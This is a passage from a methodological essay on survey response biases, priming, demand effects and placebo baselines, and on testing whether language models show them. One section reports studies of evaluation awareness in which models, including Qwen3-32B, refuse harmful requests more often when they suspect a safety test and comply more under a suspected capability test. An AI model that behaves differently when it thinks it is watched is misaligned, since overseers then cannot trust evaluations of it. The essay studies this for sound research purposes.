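Subtracting gives s = 0.164, so p is 0.432/0.836, or about 52%. The plain average of the two results, 51.4%, is close to this, which is why survey researchers often include statements in both directions. But the average is this close only because opinion was evenly divided. If p were 90% with the same amount of acquiescence, the two versions would give 91.6% and 75.2%, which average 83.4%. Reversing a statement stops acquiescence from favouring one side, but acquiescence still pulls the average towards 50%.

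The answer options also affect which kinds of answer people consider. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment by Schuman and Presser on what people most want from a job. With five options on a card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Without a card, only 21.3% gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60% gave answers that fitted none of the five options. Offering a middle position raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points in one set of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another.

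Question format can also affect reports of facts such as income, where it is harder than with opinions to argue that the options changed the question. In another experiment that Kalton and Schuman report, some people were asked whether their family income was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on until they said no. Others heard the same amounts in descending order, starting at $25,000. In the first group, 37.5% reported a family income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. Both series measured the same fact, so at least one must have produced many wrong answers.

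Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that even the range of a scale can change people's answers. They asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group got a low scale, with options from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while the other got a high scale whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Of those with the low scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those with the high scale. People who can't remember exactly seem to assume that the middle of the scale describes a typical viewer and place themselves relative to it. Many Labs, a large replication project, later reproduced this result and the forbid/allow difference.

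### The order of the options

Changing the order of the options can also change how many people choose each one. A primacy effect favours options at the start of a list, and a recency effect favours those at the end. The usual explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. A person reading a list can stop at the first acceptable option. On the telephone, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, so people are still considering the last option when they have to reply.

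Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested for order effects in 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys. Each question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%. The effects were larger when a question was hard to understand, especially among respondents with little education. They were also larger when many questions had come before. Both patterns would be expected if respondents were saving effort.

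A shift of 2 points is easy to miss in a single experiment. The average experiment had 853 people, or about 426 per version, which gives a standard error of roughly 3.4 points for the difference between versions. Holbrook and colleagues could measure the shift only because they had hundreds of experiments. Alternating the order is enough for most polling purposes.

### Typos as a comparison

Language models can access the whole list of options when they answer, so nothing forces them to forget the early ones. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they still react to wording and order as people do. The paper repeated survey experiments on models and also made an early attempt to separate a specific effect from general prompt sensitivity.

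"Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?" took questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and changed them in eight ways. Five changes were known to affect people's answers: turning a question into a statement to agree with, switching between "allow" and "forbid", reversing the order of the options, adding "don't know", and adding or removing a middle option. The other three should not affect people's answers: replacing occasional letters, swapping two letters in each longer word, and scrambling the letters between a word's first and last. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times.

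A model with human-like biases should have shifted its answers in the human direction after the survey manipulations and left them unchanged after the typos. No model showed this pattern across all five biases, and every model's answers shifted significantly after some typos. Even the most human-like model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, reacted to typos in the questions for three of the five biases. Chat models, which were further trained on human feedback, tended to react less than their base versions to the survey manipulations and more to the typos.

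The comparison was an advance, but its standard for counting a model as reacting to typos was lenient. It ran 15 typo tests on each model, three for each bias. At a 5% significance level, a model that ignored typos would have about a 54% chance of at least one significant result, if the tests were independent. Chance is unlikely to explain why all nine models met the standard, though it may explain some of the individual results. Subtracting the shift after typos from the shift after the wording change would give a better estimate of the effect specific to the wording, because one shift can be significant and the other not even when they are nearly the same size.

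Some of the wording changes also altered more of the question than their names suggest. In one "allow/forbid" pair, the first version asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit if citizens fail to meet some requirements. The second asks whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid in any way. A model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to the difference between a privilege and a right rather than to the difference between the two verbs.

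*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) extended the approach to 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Nine newer models answered the original and eleven altered versions of each question, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to about 2,000%. In this respect the models resembled telephone respondents more than people reading a written list, who lean slightly towards the first option.

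Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a model's 25 answers to an altered question had exactly the same distribution as its answers to the original. When the options were reversed, the distributions matched on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for the smallest Llama. They conclude that larger models are more robust. But randomness in a model's answers also lowers the match rate. A model evenly split between two options would reproduce its own distribution only about 11% of the time if asked the identical question 25 more times. The small models did answer more randomly, so some of their mismatches would probably have occurred without any change to the question. A second set of 25 answers to each original question would have shown how many.

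### Separating position, label and content

Most multiple-choice prompts put a letter or number in front of each option. A model may favour a position, such as the last line, or a label, such as the letter A. Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the text of the options but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so an option that moved from the top to the bottom also changed letter. Rupprecht and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of their reversal. In one, the numbers stay in place, and in the other, they move with the options.

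Keeping the labels in place when the options swap order can hide a model's preferences for both position and label. Suppose a model's choice of "approve" on a policy question depends on content, position and label, and their effects add up. The content shifts the choice 6 percentage points towards approval. An option gains 10 points when placed last and loses 10 when placed first, and it gains 8 with the label A and loses 8 with the label B. The experimenter prepares four prompts, covering every combination of order and labelling for the two options, and counts how often the model answers with each letter.

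| Options as listed | Model answers "A" | Model approves |
|---|---|---|
| A. Approve, B. Disapprove | 54% | 54% |
| B. Approve, A. Disapprove | 62% | 38% |
| A. Disapprove, B. Approve | 42% | 58% |
| B. Disapprove, A. Approve | 74% | 74% |

Before averaging, the experimenter translates each letter back into the answer it stood for. In the second prompt, 62% A means 62% disapproval, so approval is 38%. Average approval is then (54 + 38 + 58 + 74)/4 = 56%, the true leaning of 6 points above an even split. The experimenter can also measure the position and label preferences from the same four numbers. Approval averages 66% when it comes last and 46% when it comes first, a difference of 20 points. It averages 64% with the label A and 48% with B, a difference of 16 points.

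An experimenter who used only the two prompts in alphabetical order would also get the right average, since (54 + 58)/2 is 56. But because the preference for the last line and the preference for the letter A nearly cancel, the two results would differ by just 4 points, and position would seem to have almost no effect. A new layout with different labels could then produce an unexpected swing.

Four unordered options have 24 possible orders and 24 possible labellings, which makes 576 prompts. Sixteen are enough to show every option once in each combination of position and label, if the options rotate through the four positions and the labels rotate separately. A scale from "very important" to "not at all important" makes sense only forwards or backwards, so it needs four prompts, one for each combination of scale direction and label direction.

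Every arm of an experiment needs the full set of layouts. Suppose a model approves of something 80% of the time in any layout, and adding an irrelevant paragraph makes it pick the last option, regardless of its content, in 30% of runs. Approval falls to 56% when "approve" comes first and rises to 86% when it comes last. An experimenter who used only one layout would report a drop of 24 points or a gain of 6, depending on the layout. Averaging over both layouts gives 71%, still 9 points below the original 80%. As with acquiescence, balancing prevents the habit from favouring one side but leaves a pull towards 50%, so a shift in that direction may mean that the content of the options has less effect on the model's answers.

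*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison of models with people, used a partial version of this control. About 500 human respondents per task and 11 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families were given short descriptions of invented people, with randomly varied traits such as nationality, religion and job. The models saw each rating scale in both directions, but the numbers stayed in the same positions.

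The models reproduced some human judgments and reversed others. German respondents felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries, but some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers socially desirable behaviour that models learn in later training. If so, changing "Poland" to "Syria" in a question affects a model differently than it affects a person. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

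### One choice, two framings, 82 models

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a much wider range of models, 82 from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models had to imagine a vote in which everyone who chooses option A survives, while those who choose option B survive only if at least about half of all voters choose it. One prompt stressed the individual's survival, and the other stressed that everyone survives if B wins. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

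The share of responses choosing B rose from 4.3% under the individual framing to 68.8% under the collective framing. The shift ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek, which was not statistically significant, to 100 for Mistral. These percentages include refusals and unclear replies in the total, which makes some reversals look incomplete. For example, Claude models chose B in 71.4% of responses to the collective framing, but they never chose A and gave no valid answer in the rest.

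A gap of 64.5 points is far too large to be sampling noise. Wang and Zhang attribute it to framing because the two prompts lead to the same outcomes for each individual. But the prompts also give different information. The individual version states that whoever chooses A will survive, which a reader of the collective version has to work out. Only the collective version says that everyone can survive. The individual version also says that every living human must vote, while the collective version does not say who is voting.

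Even when the rules are identical, the best answers to the two prompts may differ. A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A in both cases. A voter who also wants to save the others has good reason to choose B if enough people seem likely to do the same, and the wording is a clue to what they will do. Few voters will risk B if they all read a text that presents A as the safe choice, but many more might if the text says that B saves everyone. Switching between A and B could then be a sensible response to a change in what others are likely to choose, much as different answers about welfare and the poor can reflect a real difference between the two.

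The experiment used only one text for each framing, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from the framing and how much from the particular wording. It also never swapped the answer letters. A constant preference for one letter would affect both prompts and could not create the gap alone, but it could enlarge the gap if it influenced answers more when the rules were harder to follow. The repetitions help little, because at a temperature of 0.1 a model mostly gives the same answer each time.

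The results also seem to depend on whether a model reasons before it answers, which matters for current models. The share choosing B rose from 5.4% under the individual framing to 81.1% under the collective one without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25.4% with it. Wang and Zhang call this comparison exploratory, and they did not assign reasoning at random, so the models that reasoned may have differed in other ways. They name the model families but not the versions, so it is unclear how many of the 82 models were among the strongest of 2026.

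A few more prompts would narrow the possible explanations for the gap. If adding "If you choose option A, you will survive" to the collective version removed most of the gap, the models had probably been responding to a missing statement of the rules. If the gap remained after that addition, a swap of the letters and several rewordings of each text, the case that the collective framing itself has an effect would be much stronger.

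## Priming and respondents who guess the purpose

How well priming works depends largely on what researchers mean by the word, because it covers procedures with very different records.

### Three things called priming

In political surveys, priming usually means raising a consideration that respondents accept as relevant to the question. Tourangeau and Rasinski did this by asking about women's rights or traditional values before abortion. The earlier questions give respondents a reason for their answer, and those who notice the influence may see nothing wrong with it.

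Social psychologists also use "priming" for the effects of incidental cues, such as a flag in the background of a photograph. The cue gives people no reason to answer one way or the other, and theories of this kind of priming usually require that people not notice the connection between the cue and their answer.

In language research, repetition priming means that people process a word faster or more accurately when they have recently encountered it. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 40 people sort nouns into living and nonliving things. The average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at a word's first appearance to 539 at its fourth.

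Ren and Wang gave the same task to 15 language models with up to 14 billion parameters and measured the log-odds of the correct answer. Among base models, which are trained only to predict text, the log-odds rose by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first and fourth appearance. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The effect was weaker in the eight models further trained to follow instructions, and in two of them repetition made the correct answer less likely.

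Most of the gain in the base models probably came from the model's earlier answers rather than from seeing the word again. Those answers were still in the conversation, so the model could look up how it had classified the word before. When Ren and Wang replaced the answers with dots, only about 15% of the effect remained in the base models, and seven of the eight instruction-trained models did worse on repeated words than on new ones.

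An experimenter who is trying to produce the first kind of priming can easily produce repetition priming by accident. Suppose the sentence about an audit reads "An auditor will check whether you were sure", and the answer options are "sure" and "unsure". A shift towards "sure" could come from the repeated word rather than the mention of an audit. The experimenter can keep the words of the answer options out of the added text, or control for the repetition by using the same words in a sentence with a different meaning.

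### Old effects under identical conditions

The Many Labs project lets us compare priming by incidental cues with the effects of question order and wording. In the project's report, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated experiments on 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Twenty-five of the samples were American, and 27 were tested in a laboratory. Everyone did the experiments in a single computer session, mostly in random order.

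Two of the experiments used incidental cues. In the flag experiment, people estimated the time of day in four photographs, two of which showed an American flag in one condition and no flag in the other. They then answered eight questions on political issues such as gun control. In the currency experiment, people filled in personal details on a page with a faint background picture of $100 bills or a blurred version of that picture. They then rated how fair they found the existing social system. The original studies reported that the flag made people more conservative and that money made them more supportive of the system.

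The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The last column gives the share of samples with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

| Effect | Original d | Replication d (99% interval) | Significant samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid/allow | 0.65 | 1.96 (1.88 to 2.04) | 97% |
| Reciprocity (foreign reporters) | 0.16 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.37) | 36% |
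| Category scales (television) | 0.50 | 0.49 (0.40 to 0.58) | 67% |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | 0% |
| Currency priming | 0.80 | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | 3% |

Two numbers in the table look doubtful. The rise from 37% to 73% in the 1948 reporters experiment corresponds to a d of about 0.8, not 0.16, so the reciprocity effect has probably shrunk since then. The new forbid/allow effect would mean a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the two versions, more than three times the gap Rugg found in 1940.

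Category scales make a cleaner comparison with flag priming. Both effects had an original d of 0.50. The category-scale effect came out at 0.49 and the flag-priming effect at 0.03 when largely the same people took part in both experiments on the same software. General inattention or a faulty program would have weakened both effects. The category-scale experiment therefore serves as a positive control, meaning a manipulation known to have an effect, and its result shows that the study could detect an effect.

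The comparison covers only two incidental cues, which are not a random sample of those psychologists have studied, so it does not show that such cues never work. The original evidence for both was also weak, with 95% intervals from 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag and from 0.05 to 1.54 for currency. Studies on any topic tend to overestimate effects when their results barely reach significance. A third reported effect, that imagining contact with a Muslim stranger makes people more willing to meet Muslims, had an interval that also barely excluded zero, and it fell from 0.86 to 0.13. Many Labs therefore cannot show how far its results reflect weak cues and how far they reflect weak earlier studies.

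It does give strong evidence that the choice of sample mattered little. Differences between the effects accounted for about 75% of the variation in the results, and differences between the samples accounted for less than 1%.

### What the original researchers replied

The journal printed several replies and a rejoinder. Monin and Oppenheimer's reply, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, objected to the design even though their own effect had replicated. Many Labs had tested it with a single story about a man rolling dice. Repeating one story in 36 places shows that the effect holds for different people, but not for other stories. They considered their earlier experiment, which used 16 situations in one laboratory, more convincing.

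Ferguson, Carter and Hassin, who ran the original flag study, accepted that the result had not replicated but did not regard the new experiment as a true repetition. Barack Obama had just become president when they collected their data in 2009, and by 2013 the flag might have had different political associations. Several other experiments in the Many Labs session also mentioned the United States, so people in the control group may already have been thinking about their country.

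Klein and colleagues checked the second objection by looking only at people who did the flag experiment first. The effect was again 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.24, which excludes an effect of 0.50 but not a small one. The objection about the political climate is harder to test afterward, because one can always find some difference between two years. It would be stronger if the researchers had specified beforehand when the flag should have an effect.

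Schwarz and Strack criticised the successful replication of their television experiment. They had built the two scales around the German average in 1983, slightly over two hours a day. Americans watched more than five hours a day in 2013, so both scales now consisted mostly of low values. Klein and colleagues answered that most participants were students, who watch much less than the average American, and that the effect had hardly changed. But they accepted that identical materials may create different conditions for different respondents. This concern is stronger when the new respondent is a language model.

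### Twenty-nine laboratories and hostile words

Another well-known priming effect has also replicated poorly. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble words to form sentences. Those who had unscrambled many hostile sentences later judged a man in a story to be about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) repeated the experiment in 26 laboratories and found a difference of only 0.07 points. On a second measure, ratings of ambiguous behaviours, the difference was 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

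Critics pointed out that people had taken part in crowded lecture halls. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment under quieter conditions in 29 laboratories (*A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, 2021). People unscrambled 30 sentences, of which either 24 or none were hostile, then read the story and rated the man. With the standard materials and 2,123 people, the priming effect was d = 0.09 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.22).

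Each laboratory also wrote its own hostile phrases and story, and tested them on local participants beforehand. This addresses Monin and Oppenheimer's objection, since the result no longer depends on one set of materials. With 2,579 people, d was 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The true effect may not be exactly zero, but a researcher would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09.

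McCarthy and colleagues also included positive controls. For example, participants reported their gender, their height and how many books they had read for pleasure. If men had not been taller than women on average, something would have been wrong with the data. A positive control only checks the steps it shares with the main experiment. The height comparison can show that the computer recorded the answers correctly, but not that participants took in the hostile sentences. A positive control for a language model has the same limit, so it should resemble the treatment in length, place in the prompt and type of answer.

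### When respondents guess the hypothesis

McCarthy and colleagues also asked participants whether they had seen a connection between the tasks. People who guess an experiment's purpose may give the answer they think the researcher wants. This demand effect could occur in almost any experiment with a visible purpose.

Asking people afterwards what they guessed does not show whether the guess changed their answers. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, instead told a random part of their respondents the hypothesis. They then measured whether this changed the treatment effect:

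demand effect = (treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people not told)

They applied the method to five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 Americans. In one experiment, people chose between news articles from Fox News, MSNBC and USA Today, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer the outlet friendly to their party. Some people got no explanation, some got a hint, and some were told the full hypothesis. In a second survey, some people were told that the researchers expected this preference, and others were told that the researchers expected the opposite.

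Knowing the hypothesis did not move the results towards it in either survey. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military force and by about 5 points in one on welfare. It had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. So at least some people can produce a demand effect, but they do not seem to do so without a reward.

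Inattention may explain part of this. Only a third of the people who were given no explanation could later pick the correct hypothesis from a list. Stating it outright raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. Even with the 19-point increase, if the treatment effect had been inflated by 20 points among the people who learned the hypothesis this way, the average effect would have risen by only 3.8 points, which is hard to detect. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), describes a similar argument by the researcher Gaurav Sood.

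Mummolo and Peterson looked for such hidden effects among people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey. In the next experiment, the treatment effect was 6 points larger for them than for others, with a standard error of 4. Even if a wish to please caused the whole difference, it would inflate a typical effect by only 2 or 3 points. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, also concluded that demand effects are usually modest. They tried to push participants' answers in both directions in 11 standard tasks, and the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

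These results offer little reassurance about language models. A model processes the whole prompt, so an experimenter can't rely on inattention to keep it from picking up the study's purpose. Training on human feedback may also reward agreement with what the user seems to want. But the same design works on models, and running it costs only a few dollars.

Suppose a sentence about an audit raises the share of answers in which a model admits uncertainty from 40% to 50%. The experimenter then repeats both arms twice, once with an added statement that researchers expect audits to make models more open about uncertainty, and once with a statement that they expect audits to make models less open about it.

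| Stated expectation | Without audit sentence | With audit sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| More open | 42% | 60% | +18 |
| Less open | 41% | 44% | +3 |

In this example, the effect of the audit sentence depends heavily on the experimenter's stated expectation. The last two rows differ by one word, so the 15-point gap between their effects is very unlikely to come from the length of the added text. Comparing either row with only the first would not rule out length as the cause. The audit sentence still has a positive effect when the stated expectation points the other way, but confirming an effect of 3 points would take many more answers than confirming one of 10.

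### Experiments that a model may have read about

A language model may not need to guess the hypothesis of a classic experiment, because its training data probably includes many of the textbooks, articles and websites that describe the experiment, often with its results. A model given Rugg's question about speeches against democracy could therefore reproduce the published asymmetry without any general tendency to treat "forbid" and "allow" differently. It could also answer consistently because the same texts present inconsistency as a mistake.

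The closest human parallel is the experienced survey participant. Mummolo and Peterson cite studies in which treatment effects were smaller among people who had taken part in many experiments. Recognizing an experiment can weaken an effect as well as strengthen it, so an experimenter cannot correct for recognition by assuming one direction.

A better control is to write new items with the same structure as the famous one. In the experiment on Communist reporters, respondents say whether each of two rivals should grant the other a favour, and they clearly prefer one side. Researchers could instead ask supporters of a football club whether a rival should let their team use its training ground, and whether their own club should do the same for the rival. Respondents must still prefer one side, since Stark and colleagues found that the order effect disappears without that preference. Changing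 only the names may not be enough. Many Labs replaced the Communist country with North Korea, but a model could easily connect that version with the original.

One new item is too few, because its effect may differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to recognition. Suppose the famous original question produces an order effect of 36 percentage points in a model, while eight new versions average 10 points with a standard deviation of 6. The original is about four standard deviations above their average, which makes recognition a plausible explanation. An effect of 14 points would give no reason to suspect recognition. In either case, the average over the new items is the better estimate of how the model responds to this kind of question.

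Published accounts of flag priming report an effect of 0.50, but replications with thousands of Americans found practically none. If a model playing American respondents becomes more conservative after reading about a photograph with a flag, its responses match the published claim rather than those people's behavior. The model may have learned the claim, or it may react to any mention of a flag. Testing cues that no published study has used would help distinguish these explanations.

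An experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the source of a question. A correct answer shows that the model could have recognised the experiment, but a wrong answer proves little, because training may have shaped the model's response to the question even if the model can't name the source.

### A model that notices a test

Even with new items, a model may notice that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can distort an experiment if one arm looks more like a test than the other. The audit sentence, for example, may change the answers because the model becomes more careful when someone checks its work, or because the sentence makes the conversation look like an exam.

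Experiments on evaluation awareness often have a similar problem. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with either test-like or everyday instructions. The test-like instructions lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, with little consistent gain in accuracy. But they also asked the model to show its work, while the everyday instructions asked only for the answer. The experiment therefore varied several things at once, and the request to show work could have lengthened the reasoning in any setting.

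An experimenter can separate a prompt's purpose from its format by crossing the two in a two-by-two design. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers had previously trained such probes to tell benchmark questions (standard test questions for AI) from ordinary chat messages, and had taken success as a sign of evaluation awareness. Devbunova added both chat messages rewritten in benchmark format (for instance, as multiple-choice questions) and opening lines from a set of test dialogues. The table gives the share of prompts that the probe classified as evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B.

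| Purpose and format | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had evidently learned to recognise the benchmark format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups, so length does not explain the result. Tone does not explain it either, because the probe still classified chat messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic style.

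What the probe learned from all four groups is less clear. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, though these lines contain little to suggest a test. It may have picked up other differences between the dialogue dataset and the chat messages, such as topic or vocabulary. Crossing format with purpose works only if the prompts in the four cells are otherwise alike, which is difficult when they come from different collections.

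In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) directly asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters whether a text came from an evaluation. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. On 500 chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts fell to about 0.5. Their earlier success had depended largely on format. Such scores also vary with the prompt's wording.

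To find out whether signs of a test change behaviour, Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Since opposite claims about whether this was a test had almost the same effect, awareness of a test is unlikely to be the main cause. Both introductions may have made the request seem more serious. Two others changed the average by only 0.1 points, which suggests that added text does not always lower compliance.

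Nayan and colleagues attribute the shifts to framing partly because of a benign control with 120 harmless requests. Compliance in that control changed by 0.0014 on average and by at most 0.0083, which is one request in 120. However, the compared prompts were byte-identical, so the control shows only that the software and scoring add hardly any noise. To measure general prompt sensitivity, an experimenter would need to add an irrelevant sentence to the same harmful requests. Adding one to harmless requests would reveal little, because models comply with nearly all of them and compliance has little room to shift.

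The effect of suspecting a test can depend on what the test seems to measure. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests and read its written reasoning with the help of another model. Qwen3-32B refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of capabilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of safety.

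The more alarming requests might produce both more thoughts of a safety test and more refusals, so Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same request. Compliance was still 32.1 percentage points higher when the model suspected a capability test (95% interval 20.4 to 42.0). But the model arrived at these thoughts by itself, and whatever prompted them may also have influenced the answer.

They got better evidence by inserting the thought themselves. They took reasoning that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence and let the model continue from there. Ten of 11 inserted sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction relative to a general remark about being tested. Compliance was 21.9 points higher after a sentence about testing the ability to follow complex instructions than after one about testing the ability to refuse. Part of the paper's results section has the direction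 reversed, but in both the abstract and the discussion, thoughts of a capability test led to more compliance. Both sentences interrupt the reasoning and mention a test, so the difference between them can be attributed to their content much more confidently than a difference from untouched reasoning could.

In the audit experiment, therefore, it is not enough to ask only whether the model noticed a test, because it might take the audit as a check on its knowledge in one prompt and on its honesty in another. The experimenter can vary the apparent purpose by naming what the auditor will look at, and can also run prompts with and without the audit sentence in two formats, an exam question and an ordinary request for help. Suppose the sentence raises admissions of uncertainty by 12 points in the exam format and by 3 in the ordinary one. The effect would then depend on format, perhaps because the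 exam already looks like a test, or because multiple-choice options make "unsure" easier to choose. Asking for a written answer in both formats would remove the second explanation, but running the exam format with and without an "unsure" option would not settle the question. Dropping the answers in which the model mentions a test would not be a substitute, because the audit sentence itself affects which answers mention one.

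## Placebo conditions and paraphrase baselines

What an experimenter can conclude from the effect of the audit sentence depends on the text used for comparison.

### What each comparison can show

Many survey experiments compare two framings without a group that sees neither. Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk (2007), in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined*, argue for including such a group. Without it, a difference in responses between the two framings could come from either framing or both.

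*Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) shows how much such a design can hide. In one experiment, two groups read about a request by the Ku Klux Klan to hold a rally at Ohio State University. One group's text stressed free speech and the other's stressed public safety. A third group saw only the words "Please continue", and a fourth read an unrelated text. Everyone then said whether they would allow the rally. In a parallel experiment, the treatment was an argument against forgiving student loans. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

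| Text | Compared with no text | Compared with an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Rally, free speech | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Rally, public safety | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Student loans | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The free-speech and safety texts pushed opinion about the rally in the same direction, although most readers would guess from the gap between them alone that the first raised support and the second lowered it. That gap is 0.09 standard deviations whichever baseline one uses. Because the two texts share the same baseline groups, switching baselines must move both effects by the same amount in the same direction. Both effects shrank by 0.03, so they must have the same sign. Both texts probably increased support for allowing the rally, since both report that courts have upheld the Klan's right to speak.

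Comparing a text with no text shows what happens when someone adds the text, but it does not separate the effect of the message from the effect of reading something. A placebo condition does, because it shares the treatment's incidental features, such as added length, but not its content. Compared with the placebo, the safety text no longer had a statistically significant effect. The 0.03 drop was not itself significant and may be due to chance, but a borderline result can evidently depend on the choice of baseline.

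### Choosing a placebo, or five thousand

The content of any placebo text can itself affect responses. If the text described a street fight, its readers might become less willing to allow a rally, and the treatment would look more effective than it is. Porter and Velez reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently. They borrow the idea of nonspecific effects from medicine, where it refers to effects that come from a treatment's incidental features. A researcher who does not know which of these effects are present cannot pick a single text that reproduces them, so Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebo texts.

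To do this, they had GPT-2, an early language model, write 5,000 different placebo texts for two experiments with 2,975 participants in total. Because there were more texts than participants, most people in the placebo group read a text that nobody else did.

Suppose unrelated texts shift answers by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across texts. A baseline from one text will typically be off by 0.10, as much as the whole effect of the safety text, no matter how many people read that one text. Averaging over 100 texts reduces the typical error to 0.10/√100, or 0.01. The treatment needs several wordings for the same reason.

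Averaging does not remove anything that the texts have in common. Porter and Velez's participants judged the placebos to be less like genuine news than the treatment texts and more like the work of a computer, though most still had at least moderate confidence in them. A shared emotional tone would be a more serious problem. If most of the placebos were gloomy, averaging over 5,000 of them would give a very precise estimate of the effect of reading something gloomy. Crabtree and Marx, in *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, measured the sentiment of 1,083,750 potential placebos that GPT-2 had generated from 4,335 opening phrases, and they advise caution in using GPT-2 to generate placebos.

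For the audit experiment, a placebo could say that someone will file the answers, or that someone will translate them. These sentences match the audit sentence in length and grammar, and they mention a person who handles the answers. But the closer a placebo is to the treatment, the more likely it is to contain part of what makes the treatment work, and the comparison then understates the effect. For example, a model may infer that a translator will notice mistakes in the answers.

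### Lists of equal length

List experiments in surveys show what happens when only the treatment group gets extra text. These experiments let people admit to something sensitive without saying so directly. The control group sees, for example, four harmless statements and reports how many are true, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the average count is 1.9 in the treatment group and 1.7 in the control group, the researcher concludes that the sensitive statement is true for 20% of people.

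A list experiment works only if lengthening the list has no effect of its own. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, tested that assumption in a face-to-face survey in Singapore. They gave 757 people four neutral statements. Another 492 people got the same four plus a plausible statement that was false for everybody, which said that the prime minister had invited them to dinner the following week. The average number of statements people counted as true should have been the same in both groups, but it was 1.72 with four statements and 1.85 with five.

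A list experiment with that flaw would produce an estimate of 33% for a trait that 20% of people have, if a sensitive statement inflates counts as much as the impossible one did. The size of the rise is uncertain, because the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.24. Pooling this result with earlier studies gives a rise of about 0.08, which is still as large as many effects that researchers report from list experiments.

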